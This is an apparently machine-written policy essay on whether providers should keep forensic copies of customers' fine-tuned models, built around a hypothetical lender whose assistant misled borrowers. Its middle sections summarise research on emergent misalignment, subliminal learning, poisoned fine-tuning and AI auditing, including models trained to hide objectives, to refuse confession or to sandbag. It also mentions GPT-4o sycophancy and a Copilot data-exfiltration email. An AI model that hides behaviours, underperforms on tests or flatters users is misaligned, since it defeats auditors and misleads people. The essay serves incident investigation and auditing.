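# Should AI providers keep forensic copies of customers' fine-tuned models for incident investigation?

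## What a provider holds after a customer fine-tunes a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples, so that it learns a particular task, style or body of knowledge. Several technology companies sell it as a cloud service. The customer uploads examples, and the company, or provider, trains a variant of a general model on them and hosts it, normally for that customer alone. Customers can usually delete their variants at any time. If a deleted variant turns out to have harmed people, nobody may be able to show what it was or why it behaved as it did, which raises the question of whether providers should keep a restricted copy for investigators.

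Suppose a consumer lender fine-tunes an assistant on transcripts of its staff answering borrowers. The assistant goes live on 1 March and for two months wrongly tells some borrowers who have fallen behind that they can skip payments without penalty. On 1 May the lender moves to a newer model and deletes the old one as ordinary housekeeping. The first complaints arrive on 1 November, from people who now have default fees and damaged credit records. A regulator asks the lender why the assistant gave that advice, and the lender asks the provider. Whether the provider can answer depends on what was stored from the fine-tuning job and how much of that the deletion removed.

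### One job, from upload to deletion

Fine-tuning begins with a training file that holds one example per line. Here, each line would pair a borrower's question with the answer the lender wants. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives the same numbers and a limit of 512 MB per file. A lender's file would probably contain thousands of exchanges, many about real people's debts.

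Next the lender picks a base model, the general model from which training starts, and a few settings. The settings determine how many times training runs through the file (each full pass is an epoch), how many examples it processes at once, and how much it adjusts the model after each batch. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. OpenAI's guide shows the record of one finished job, which used a 1,058-byte file and GPT-4.1 nano as the base model. Training made ten passes, processing 1,700 tokens (word fragments) in total, and took about fifteen minutes.

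A fine-tuning job also leaves behind a job record. OpenAI's reference page *Jobs* lists the record's fields, which include the customer's organisation, the IDs of the training and results files, the settings, the seed, the start and finish times and the name of the new model. A separate log lists events during training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a variant in which the customer writes a grader, a program that gives each of the model's responses a numeric reward. The grader shapes the model's behaviour at least as much as the examples do, and the job record includes its configuration.

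So a provider already has something close to a manifest, a short record that identifies a model without containing it. But the record has no field for a hash of the weights, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The provider could perhaps rerun the job from the record if it still had the training file and the base model. Microsoft tells customers that the same seed and settings should give the same result, but that results "might differ in rare cases".

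Training produces new weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. In full fine-tuning, every number in the base model can change. The more common commercial method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses, and it works differently. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it (up to a scaling factor):

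W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The adapter is the collection of these thin matrices. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, "adapter size" is a setting the customer can choose. A larger adapter has more trainable numbers and can learn more complex tasks, but it needs more data and time.

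An adapter works only with its base model, because it encodes a difference from that exact set of weights and is close to meaningless on top of any other. If a provider saves the lender's adapter but later discards the base model, the saved adapter is of very little use.

A fine-tuning job also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Providers save them because a model can improve for a few epochs and then start memorising its examples, in which case the customer may prefer an earlier version. OpenAI makes a checkpoint at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. Microsoft also leaves the customer with the three most recent, and makes an extra one if the customer pauses the job. The customer can deploy any of these checkpoints as a working model.

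This complicates an investigation. The lender may have deployed the second-to-last checkpoint, in which case a copy of the final model would be the wrong one to examine. Microsoft also lets customers copy checkpoints between subscriptions, and deleting the original presumably doesn't delete the copy. Both companies let customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model, so the lender's assistant could be built on an earlier customer model that the lender has also deleted.

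Some providers check the model before they let it run. Microsoft screens the training data and, if it finds harmful content above a set severity, fails the job and names the category, such as violence or self-harm. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses, but logs only whether the model is deployable. The lender's assistant would very likely have passed, since polite false statements about late fees are very different from violent content. The regulator would get only the verdict, without the test prompts or the model's responses.

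Once the model is live, it generates billing records and logs of prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so the lender's last conversations would normally be gone by the end of May. Billing records may last longer, since the customer has no obvious way to delete them. The OpenAI job record includes the number of billable training tokens. Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed fine-tuned model, whether or not anyone uses it, so its invoices show roughly when the model was available. A regulator could learn from billing records that a model existed and on which dates it ran, but not what it told borrowers.

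Copies can also end up outside the provider. OpenAI's job settings let a customer send training metrics to Weights and Biases, an outside service for tracking training runs.

### Hosted weights and downloadable weights

On most commercial services, the customer never gets the weights. OpenAI's guide ends with the customer receiving a model ID to use in requests. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that customers cannot download fine-tuned versions of models that Microsoft hosts from its catalogue and bills by the token. According to *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages and stores the models that customers create on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. If the lender used such a service, the provider held the only copies of the model, and once they are deleted the lender has no copy to give the regulator.

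Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning of openly released models, among others. By contrast, under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company may let customers store, modify, download and extract the weights of certain open models, along with the changes they have made to them. This permission doesn't cover the company's own proprietary models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. A customer who has downloaded a model can alter it and keep running it after the provider's copy is gone.

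The usefulness of a retained copy depends on whether the customer can download the weights. If the weights never leave the provider, its copy matches the model that borrowers talked to, subject to the checkpoint problem. If the customer can download them, the provider's copy shows what the customer took on a certain date, but the customer may have later run something else on its own servers. The case for requiring providers to keep copies is therefore stronger for closed, hosted services than for services like Thinking Machines Lab's, at least when customers run the models themselves.

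### Who can delete what, and when

All five providers delete customers' material in some way, but they differ on when and on who decides. Only Google publishes a maximum deletion time that could cover a deleted model. In its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google Cloud promises to carry out a customer's deletion "within a maximum period of 180 days", unless the law requires storage.

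| Provider | Training file | Fine-tuned model | Copies left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps it until the customer deletes it or an expiry date set by the customer passes | Keeps the job until the customer deletes it | Retention table gives no period |
| Microsoft | Customer may delete it at any time | Customer may delete it at any time | Data-handling page gives no period |
| Google Cloud | Customer's own storage bucket | Customer may delete it | 180 days at most for customer data, unless the law requires storage |
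| AWS | Does not store it once the job is complete | Customer may delete it | Encryption page gives no period |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 30 days for export after the contract ends, then deletion at the company's discretion | 30 days for export where the weights are downloadable | Duty to return or destroy exempts routine backups |

Where the last column has a gap, an outsider cannot tell whether copies remain. OpenAI says it removes objects in its Assistants API, a different product, from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. For fine-tuning jobs, its table lists only "until deleted". Microsoft's data-handling page refers customers to a general data protection addendum for other details.

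What remains also depends on what the customer deletes. OpenAI lists files and fine-tuning jobs as separate entries, and Microsoft describes deleting the deployment, the model and the uploaded files as separate steps, the last only "if necessary". Microsoft also removes a deployment automatically after 15 idle days, but the model remains and the customer can deploy it again. A lender that deletes the model but forgets the training file leaves that file for the regulator to examine. A single deletion removes more on Google's service. Google Cloud's *Delete a model from Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* warns that deleting a model also deletes all its versions and evaluations, though the training file stays in the customer's bucket.

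Providers rarely publish what happens after a customer clicks delete. The fullest account is a white paper by Google Cloud (2018), which is old, but its overall time limit matches the current contract. Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours. It may then keep the data recoverable for up to 30 days in case the customer made a mistake. Clearing the active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Backups, which are large snapshots of whole systems, expire within six months. Google may destroy the encryption key earlier, which makes the data unreadable even while it remains on a backup.

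On this schedule the lender's 180 days run out on 28 October, four days before the first complaint. And an earlier complaint might not have helped, since the remains would have been one fragment of a disaster-recovery snapshot, possibly without its key. Leftover backups are a poor substitute for a copy that somebody kept on purpose. (Whether a tuned model even counts as "customer data" under the addendum depends on definitions elsewhere in the customer's agreement. In an older white paper, Google Cloud told customers separately that they could delete adapters at any time.)

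Google's exception covers only storage that the law requires, so it doesn't apply when Google simply wants to keep evidence. To archive every deleted model that counts as customer data without breaking its promise, Google would need either a statute requiring it or new contract terms.

Thinking Machines Lab has kept more discretion, because its contract says it "may" delete or overwrite customer content after the 30 days but does not require it to. It has also committed to retaining that content only as needed to provide the service and comply with the law, which would make a voluntary archive hard to justify. However, the contract defines customer content in terms of prompts, outputs and datasets. It mentions downloadable weights separately when it grants the export period, but not in the sentence on deletion, and I am unsure how a court would read that. The export period also does not apply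 when the company ends the contract because the customer broke it, for example by violating the acceptable use policy. Investigators are most likely to ask about these customers' models.

OpenAI keeps the training file until the customer removes it, whereas AWS keeps only the model after the job ends. But AWS warns that fine-tuned models "can replay some of the fine tuning data" in their responses, so the model can still hold some of the file. It advises customers who have trained on confidential material by mistake to delete the model, clean the data and train again. A provider that kept a copy of every deleted model, even openly, would take that remedy away. This is probably the most concrete objection to blanket retention that can be drawn from any provider's own documentation, and it applies to the lender's borrowers as much as to the lender.

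### OpenAI's exit and the retirement of base models

A fine-tuned model can also go out of use without the customer deleting it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs after 6 January 2027.

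Customers' existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts off the base model. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that will happen on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced an earlier round in April 2026, with fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini ending on 23 October 2026. Together, the two rounds cover every base model that OpenAI's guides list for supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for longer access, but most will lose access by mid-January 2027.

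OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API. This definition does not cover what happens to the weights. When a customer asked about retention in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How long are fine tuned models retained?*, another participant replied that there was no defined retention period. The reply does not bind OpenAI, but it is consistent with the published table, in which "until deleted" is the only limit. On 15 January OpenAI may be holding many customers' models that nobody can run and nobody has asked it to delete, and it will have to decide what to do with them.

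Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Google offers it for its Gemini models, AWS offers it on Bedrock, and Thinking Machines Lab offers it for open models. Microsoft offers it for models including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5 (in private preview), and several open models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

Microsoft also keeps OpenAI's older models running for longer than OpenAI does. A Microsoft employee's February 2026 post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), gave 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for deployed fine-tuned versions of those two models. Existing customers could keep training them until at least "2026-09-31", which presumably means the end of September, since that date does not exist. For the GPT-4.1 models, deployments last a year beyond the end of training. The same base model can therefore be retired at one host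 and still running at another, which matters to anyone with a saved adapter, because the adapter needs its base model to run.

The lender's regulator may find an invoice, a job record and a training file, or only the invoice, depending on the provider and on how much the lender deleted. The lender's deletion was meant to remove the model itself. A provider could respond by keeping only a manifest of each deleted model. It could instead keep a forensic copy, which is an access-restricted copy of the adapter or the full weights kept only for investigation, with or without the training file and the logs. Either would need a retention window, a fixed period after deletion, at the end of which the provider destroys what it kept. The question is which items from a fine-tuning job, if any, should survive the customer's deletion, for whom, and for how long.

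## What a saved model can show that logs and training data cannot

Which items are worth keeping depends on what an investigator could learn from each. By 1 November, the regulator's best evidence may be one borrower's screenshot, in which the lender's assistant promises that skipping a payment costs nothing. The screenshot shows the answer but not its cause, which could be any of several different faults.

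### Six explanations for one wrong answer

- The base model. It may have absorbed the idea that lenders usually waive late fees, in which case other customers' variants may give the same answer.
- The fine-tuning. Some of the lender's staff may have told borrowers this, and the assistant learned to copy them. Training can also change a model in ways that nobody would guess from the examples.
- The prompt. The lender's system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) may have told the assistant to reassure anxious borrowers.
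- Retrieved documents. Many assistants look up passages in company files before answering, and one of the lender's files may describe a payment holiday that ended last year.
- A tool. If the assistant queried the lender's account system, the system may have wrongly returned a penalty of zero.
- A later update. Somebody may have changed the assistant since the borrower used it, so that the regulator is examining a different system.

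*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives investigators a similar list. Most entries are attacks, such as planting bad training examples or tampering with documents. But the list also includes the possibility that nobody attacked the system and it gave a harmful answer while working as designed, which is the obvious place for the lender to start.

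*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses well-known public examples of three of the six explanations. In April 2025 an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on a change to the system prompt. Researchers also found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data, a flaw that Microsoft then fixed. The GPT-4o case is a reason to expect less from any archive. OpenAI presumably had every version of the model and full training records, but it could still only hypothesize that several changes had each looked good alone and caused the problem together.

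All three cases concern companies' own products. It is hard to tell from public sources how often customers' fine-tuned models cause harm. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, which would probably describe the lender's model only as "an AI chatbot". Ezell and colleagues point out that the two databases' records also lack activity logs and system details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller reporting form. The form includes the model's name and version, but its questions about the system don't cover whether a customer had fine-tuned it. The public record therefore can't show how many failed investigations would have succeeded with a saved copy, so the case for keeping copies has to rest mainly on experiments.

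Different saved items help to decide between different explanations:

| Rival explanations | What separates them |
|---|---|
| Base model or fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model and its exact base model |
| Fine-tuning or system prompt | The fine-tuned model and the prompt in force at the time |
| Fine-tuning or retrieved documents | The fine-tuned model and a dated copy of the document store |
| Model or tool | Records of what the tool returned |
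| Original assistant or later update | A dated version record and a copy of the earlier version |
| Bad examples or a side effect of training | The training file and the fine-tuned model |

Logs can sometimes settle the matter without a model. If a log shows that the assistant received a document promising a free payment holiday and repeated the promise almost word for word, few regulators would ask for more. But in less obvious cases the regulator needs to know what the assistant would have answered without the document, and a log contains only the answer it gave.

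### Running the lender's assistant again

An investigator who has the fine-tuned model, its base model, the system prompt and the documents can find out by experiment. The investigator writes perhaps 200 questions modelled on the complaints, puts each one to the system many times because answers vary at random, and measures how often the answers include the claim that borrowers can skip payments without penalty. Four set-ups are enough to begin with: the fine-tuned model and the base model, each with document retrieval on and off. The percentages below are invented to show how the patterns differ.

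| Fine-tuned, documents on | Base, documents on | Fine-tuned, documents off | Base, documents off | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 29% | 1% | Fine-tuning |
| 30% | 28% | 2% | 1% | Retrieved documents |
| 30% | 29% | 28% | 27% | Base model or system prompt |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 1% | Fine-tuning and documents together |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Something the investigator has not restored |

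If only the fine-tuned model answers incorrectly, investigators would look for the cause in the lender's training examples or in how the provider trained on them. The lender would have to explain what its staff had been telling borrowers, while the provider could show that its base model answered correctly. If both models answer incorrectly only when given the documents, the lender's files are the problem and the provider bears little responsibility.

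If all four set-ups give wrong answers, the investigator removes the system prompt and tries again. If the answers are still wrong, the base model is the likely cause. This result would matter most to people outside the case, because every other customer who built on that model could have the same problem. The lender could discover this on its own only while the provider still offered the base model.

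A less careful test would misread the fourth pattern, in which neither the documents nor the fine-tuning does much harm alone. The joint effect is a difference between two differences:

(30 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 26 percentage points

Perhaps fine-tuning made the assistant rely on the lender's files more than the base model does, and one file was out of date. An investigator who tested only the fine-tuned model would see the rate fall from 30% to 2% when the documents were removed, and would blame the documents alone. Running the base model with the same documents would show that fine-tuning also contributed.

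Failing to reproduce a wrong answer does not clear the model. The investigator may have the wrong checkpoint, a tool may have supplied the error, or the prompt may be missing. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer wolves. Every training example included a system prompt telling the model it was ChatGPT. With that prompt, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. With Qwen's usual prompt, it did so in 0.9%, below the 8.9% measured before fine-tuning, so an investigator who tested the right weights with only that prompt would have missed the preference.

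The same runs can help estimate how many borrowers received the wrong advice, which probably matters more to them than the cause does. Nobody can count the cases once the logs have expired, but multiplying the failure rate on realistic questions by the number of conversations the lender held gives a rough figure. That might help the regulator judge whether to look for ten more victims or ten thousand.

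### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by their level of access. White-box investigators have the weights, the training data and the records of how both were produced. Grey-box investigators have the deployed system's logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the weights. Black-box investigators have only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible externally.

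The paper illustrates the levels of access with an invented incident at a financial advice firm, whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access. It finds that a suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured, so it reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or its inputs. The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

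Hosted fine-tuning splits the evidence among the borrower, the lender and the provider. The borrower has the screenshot. The lender wrote the training examples and may still have the original transcripts, but it never had the weights. The provider has the weights until the lender deletes them, but may never have seen the lender's documents if the lender ran retrieval on its own servers. Neither the lender nor the provider has full white-box access alone, so they must cooperate to do the comparison runs.

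Evidence also disappears at different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence from fastest to slowest to disappear. The third column shows how their ranking applies to the lender.

| Rank | Evidence | Likely state on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the AI chips | Gone within moments |
| 2 | The full text the model received for each answer | Gone unless somebody logged it |
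| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Gone unless somebody captured it |
| 4 | Memory of the host servers | Gone |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | Provider's copy gone since May on a 30-day limit; the lender may have its own |
| 6 | Document store | Still there, but edited since spring |
| 7 | Records of tool calls and the assistant's stored memory | With the lender, if it kept them |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Deleted on 1 May |
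| 9 | Training data and its history | Transcripts probably with the lender; training file perhaps with the provider |

The durable evidence at the bottom of the ranking often explains the most about an incident's cause, and the provider usually holds it. The people harmed first are therefore often the least able to reach it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion. They infer it from how AI services are organised, not from a set of cases, and they describe their procedure as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on real investigations.

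The ranking is also less reliable where customers can delete models. It puts weights eighth of nine because they don't decay by themselves, but the lender deleted its model in one step on 1 May, while its document store and perhaps its transcripts survived. If a customer can delete a fine-tuned model, its weights may belong near the top of the ranking.

Existing advice on record-keeping only partly covers this. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying AI agents store complete inputs and outputs for an initial period, and for longer where agents help people with financial decisions. They also want change logs for each model version, covering its training data and methods, along with settings such as random seeds. For serious incidents, they want developers to let investigators use the model version involved, in the same runtime environment. This seems to require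 developers to keep the weights for some time, although Ezell and colleagues set no period.

Sidhu and colleagues are more detailed about records. Their guidelines call for inputs, outputs, version identifiers, configuration settings, dated entries for every fine-tuning and change of safeguards, and storage that makes tampering detectable. The guidelines do not mention weights. A provider and lender that kept only these records could tell the regulator when the assistant went live, which version was used and what responses each borrower received. They could not run the model again to test how it would have responded under other conditions.

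### Why the training file cannot stand in for the model

The training file is probably enough to explain many ordinary incidents. It takes up little space, people can read it, and if the lender's transcripts contain the false statement about late fees, the regulator has its explanation. The file is not enough when training has effects that a reader could not predict from it, and researchers have documented two kinds of such effects.

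The first is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, where fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples respectively. Each model answered 168 questions from outside those subjects, eight times per question. The finance model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, and the other two did so about 27% of the time.

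Results from other experiments differ on how general this is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became consistently misaligned, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. All four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also became misaligned, including one whose original training had given it unusually good behaviour. The experiments used different models and tests, and probably different definitions of misalignment, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the mixed results mean that an investigator cannot tell from a training file alone whether the bad advice in it produced a broadly harmful model.

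Two checkpoints from the same job, trained on the same file, can also behave quite differently. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned their intended task before misalignment appeared, and stopping early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. The researchers therefore ask providers to give customers access to checkpoints.

This evidence doesn't make emergent misalignment the most likely explanation for the lender, because the experiments used training sets designed to be bad, whereas most of the lender's transcripts would contain correct answers. But it does suggest that the regulator should test a saved copy on more than late fees, because the model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* behaved worst on questions about safety and harm after training on wrong career advice.

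Subliminal learning is harder to detect because the training data looks harmless. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on those numbers, the second copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences on OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and discarded any sentence containing words linked to the animal. Then they fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. For comparison, they trained another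 copy on paraphrases from a model given no favourite animal.

The preference for dolphins came out 19.1 points higher than in the comparison model, and for eagles 11.1 points higher. Elephants and wolves gained between 2 and 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points. A regulator reading that training file would find thousands of accurate sentences about how unpleasant dolphins are, and the model would like dolphins more. (These models were among those that OpenAI shut off in October, so nobody can now question them through its standard service.)

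Something similar could happen to a lender that used an AI model to reword its transcripts and remove borrowers' names. The risk is probably small, because the rewording model would need some unwanted trait, the evidence for transfer comes mainly from pairs of models that share a base model, and a liking for dolphins is very different from a tendency to give bad advice on debt. However, Cloud and colleagues reported that broader misbehaviour could also transfer through lists of numbers.

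Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. They found that it is strongest at middling adapter sizes and disappears with full fine-tuning. This is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is the more common commercial method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also describes subliminal learning in eight new training tasks, though its strength varied. In a summarising task, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

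*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested how a preference passes between two copies of a model by adding random noise to the model's weights and using the noisy version for both copies. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations, so it probably depends on accidental quirks that the two copies share. If so, reading the training data more closely would not reveal the preference, because a person cannot see those quirks in the text. An investigator would need a model that has them, which means keeping the exact base model and preferably the fine-tuned one too.

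### What investigators find when they have the model

Having the model does not guarantee that investigators will understand it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, with different access to its weights and data, to identify the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much of that success came from the weights, the data or the people. Taylor and colleagues had auditors try to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and the auditors classified one of the five correctly.

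Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They used adapters to give each of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

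Tools for inspecting the model's internals did worse than the best questioning tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The tools underperformed partly because the agent followed false leads.

This is fairly encouraging for a retention scheme, because a provider could keep the weights on its own servers and let investigators question the model there, with little loss of what these tools can find. Investigators would need more than the usual chat window, though, since having the model continue plain text requires a different kind of access. The regulator also has an advantage over the agent, which didn't know what it was looking for. Borrowers have already described the behaviour, so the regulator only needs to confirm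 it and find its source.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base, which none of the AuditBench tools did, helps more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text to both models. At each of the first five tokens they recorded the activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads, and subtracted one set from the other:

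δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

They then averaged these differences across all the texts. Both models had processed the same words, so whatever remained came from the fine-tuning. They identified the words the average most resembled, and also added an exaggerated version of the average back into the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the altered model wrote about tripling your risk to make returns.

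An AI agent with these clues identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, after asking each pair of models at most five questions. An agent without the clues managed 39% with 50 questions. The standard for success was low, since for models trained on bad advice the agent only had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. The two highest of five grades required specific details, and the agent with the clues reached them for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the clues. The method would very likely reveal that the lender's assistant was trained on conversations about overdue loans, but the regulator already knows that. It is much less certain to reveal the mistake about penalties.

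These traces also weaken when the training data is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special training examples with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces. A customer who trains on a varied mixture, as many businesses do, would leave weaker traces than the lender.

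*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a later method that compares only the scores the two models give to each possible next word, and counts the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often across a large sample of ordinary text. This method outperformed the earlier one at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part special examples. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Because the method needs only output scores, a provider could run it for a regulator without handing over any weights.

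A more experimental approach is to train an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed. This worked in two small demonstrations in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A regulator would want to check any such description by testing the model's behaviour.

Comparison methods can also report differences that aren't there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, fine-tuning can shift how a model represents an idea it already had, and some methods then report the idea as new. Even a real difference may have no effect on what the model does. The methods can also miss real differences. Hadley and Gultepe trained models in two ways to prefer certain animals, and the activation differences pointed clearly to the animal with only one of them, although the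 other produced a preference at least as strong.

### From a trace to a cause, and from a cause to fault

A regulator would ideally like to point to the transcripts that taught the assistant its mistake. Methods that try to do this go by the name of training-data attribution, and they need the model as well as the file. A common version, the influence function, scores each training example z against a question-and-answer pair q that shows the unwanted behaviour:

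influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which learning from the example pushes the weights, and ∇L(q) is the direction that would make the unwanted answer more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. A high score means the example pushed the model towards the unwanted answer. Every term depends on the weights. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

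In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three open models with planted animal preferences. They ranked the training data by score, trained new models on different parts of the ranking and measured how much of the preference each new model picked up. In one model with a preference for dogs, the top 30% of examples had as much effect as the whole file. The ranking worked noticeably less well for elephants in the same model. When the best method scored whole examples, its ranking was no better than chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. It did better when it scored individual tokens, but a regulator wants to identify a transcript, and scattered word fragments would be hard to explain to a court.

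This is a hard test because subliminal data contains no meaningful signs of the trait for the methods to detect. They may do better on a file in which some answers are plainly wrong. Still, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat attribution as an indicator, not proof of cause, so the provider's "high confidence" in their hypothetical incident seems overstated. Retraining without the suspect transcripts would be a stronger test of cause, and investigators could use the saved model to check that their retraining process reproduces the original.

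Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to have one distinct fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to investigate than ones whose problems arose by accident, and their success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how they trained the models. This weakness affects the comparison runs less, because they measure behaviour directly instead of relying on an interpretation of the weights. They are also the strongest reason to keep a model that can run.

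Even if the runs show that fine-tuning introduced the false promise about penalties, the regulator would still have to decide whether the lender should have noticed the wrong answers in its transcripts, whether it tested the assistant properly before launch, and whether the provider should have screened for more than violence and self-harm. To answer most of these questions, it would need contracts, emails and witnesses. The saved model helps with the question of testing, because the regulator can ask it a few obvious questions about missed payments and see how quickly the lender would have found the fault.

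## What it takes to store a fine-tuned model and run it again

The regulator can run the lender's assistant again in November only if the provider saved the model in May and can still rebuild the system around it. Saving an adapter costs very little, but rebuilding the rest takes planning, and even a perfect rebuild will sometimes answer the same borrower's question differently from one run to the next.

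### Storage costs

For each matrix that LoRA changes, one of the two thin matrices matches the input width and the other the output width, so the adapter's size in bytes is

size = b × r × Σ (d_in + d_out)

Here r is the rank, d_in and d_out are the input and output widths of one matrix, the sum covers every adapted matrix in every layer, and b is the bytes used to store each number.

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models are a convenient example because Meta has published their dimensions. They have 80 layers, with seven large matrices in each.

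| Matrices in one layer | Input width | Output width | Widths added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 8,192 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Key and value (2) | 8,192 | 1,024 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up (2) | 8,192 | 28,672 | 73,728 |
| Feed-forward, down (1) | 28,672 | 8,192 | 36,864 |

The total for one layer is 161,792. Multiplying by a rank of 16 and by 80 layers gives about 207 million numbers, or 0.41 GB at two bytes each. A full copy of the model takes about 141 GB, roughly 340 times as much. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised phone models, reports 17.4 million numbers and 35 MB for a rank-16 adapter on every projection of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and the formula gives the same count.

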